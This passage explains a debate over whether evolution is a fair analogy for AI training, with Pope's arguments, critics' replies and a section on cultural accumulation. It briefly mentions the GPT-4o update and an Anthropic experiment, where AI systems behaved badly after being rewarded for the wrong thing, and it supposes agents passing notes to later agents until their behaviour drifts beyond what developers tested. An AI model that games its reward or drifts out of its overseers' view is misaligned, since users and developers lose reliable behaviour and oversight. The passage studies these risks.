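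Pope makes a similar point about goals. Our ancestors had no ice cream, and modern people learn to like it because eating it triggers a reward in the brain. A modern person is a new learner raised on different experience, rather than an ancient person moved to a new environment. Two learners trained on different data will usually differ more than one trained learner does between familiar and new situations, so Pope thinks the comparison with evolution makes AI look less predictable than it is. He does accept a narrower lesson, that a learner tends to repeat what it was rewarded for. In the GPT-4o update and in Anthropic's experiment, the trouble began with rewards for the wrong thing.

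Pope attributes the sudden rise in human abilities to culture. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but in most species nearly all of that learning is lost when they die. Once people could pass on much of what they had learned, each generation started from what the last one knew. Pope argues that AI training has no such loss to fix, because every update to the weights stays in the model for the next one to build on. He still thinks AI abilities could rise quickly for other reasons, such as AI systems doing AI research.

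*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* objects that Pope's essay is misleading about evolutionary history. Young chimpanzees also learn to use tools from older ones, so having culture cannot by itself explain why only humans built cities. Something made human culture accumulate when chimpanzee culture did not, and it may have been a small genetic change. Another critic argues that Pope's standard is too strict, because if we could never reason from a historical case once we understood its particular mechanism, we would have to give up nearly all arguments from precedent.

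Both sides can be partly right, because the comparison bears on several claims. It is most useful as evidence that a small difference in a system's specification can lead to an enormous difference in its effects on the world. It is a poor guide to how far a few fine-tuning steps can change a model, since evolution adjusts the learning process and acted over hundreds of thousands of generations. It is no guide to the effect of KL penalties, because natural selection does not penalize a species for departing from its ancestors.

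Culture strengthens that last point. People who lived 50,000 years ago had almost the same genes as people today, but they had no farms, engines or antibiotics. Most of the change since then came from the knowledge and tools that people passed on. AI agents that save code, notes and instructions for later agents could build up effects in a similar way. Even if their weights stayed fixed and each agent acted just as the reference policy would in its situation, the situations could move steadily further from anything developers had tested.
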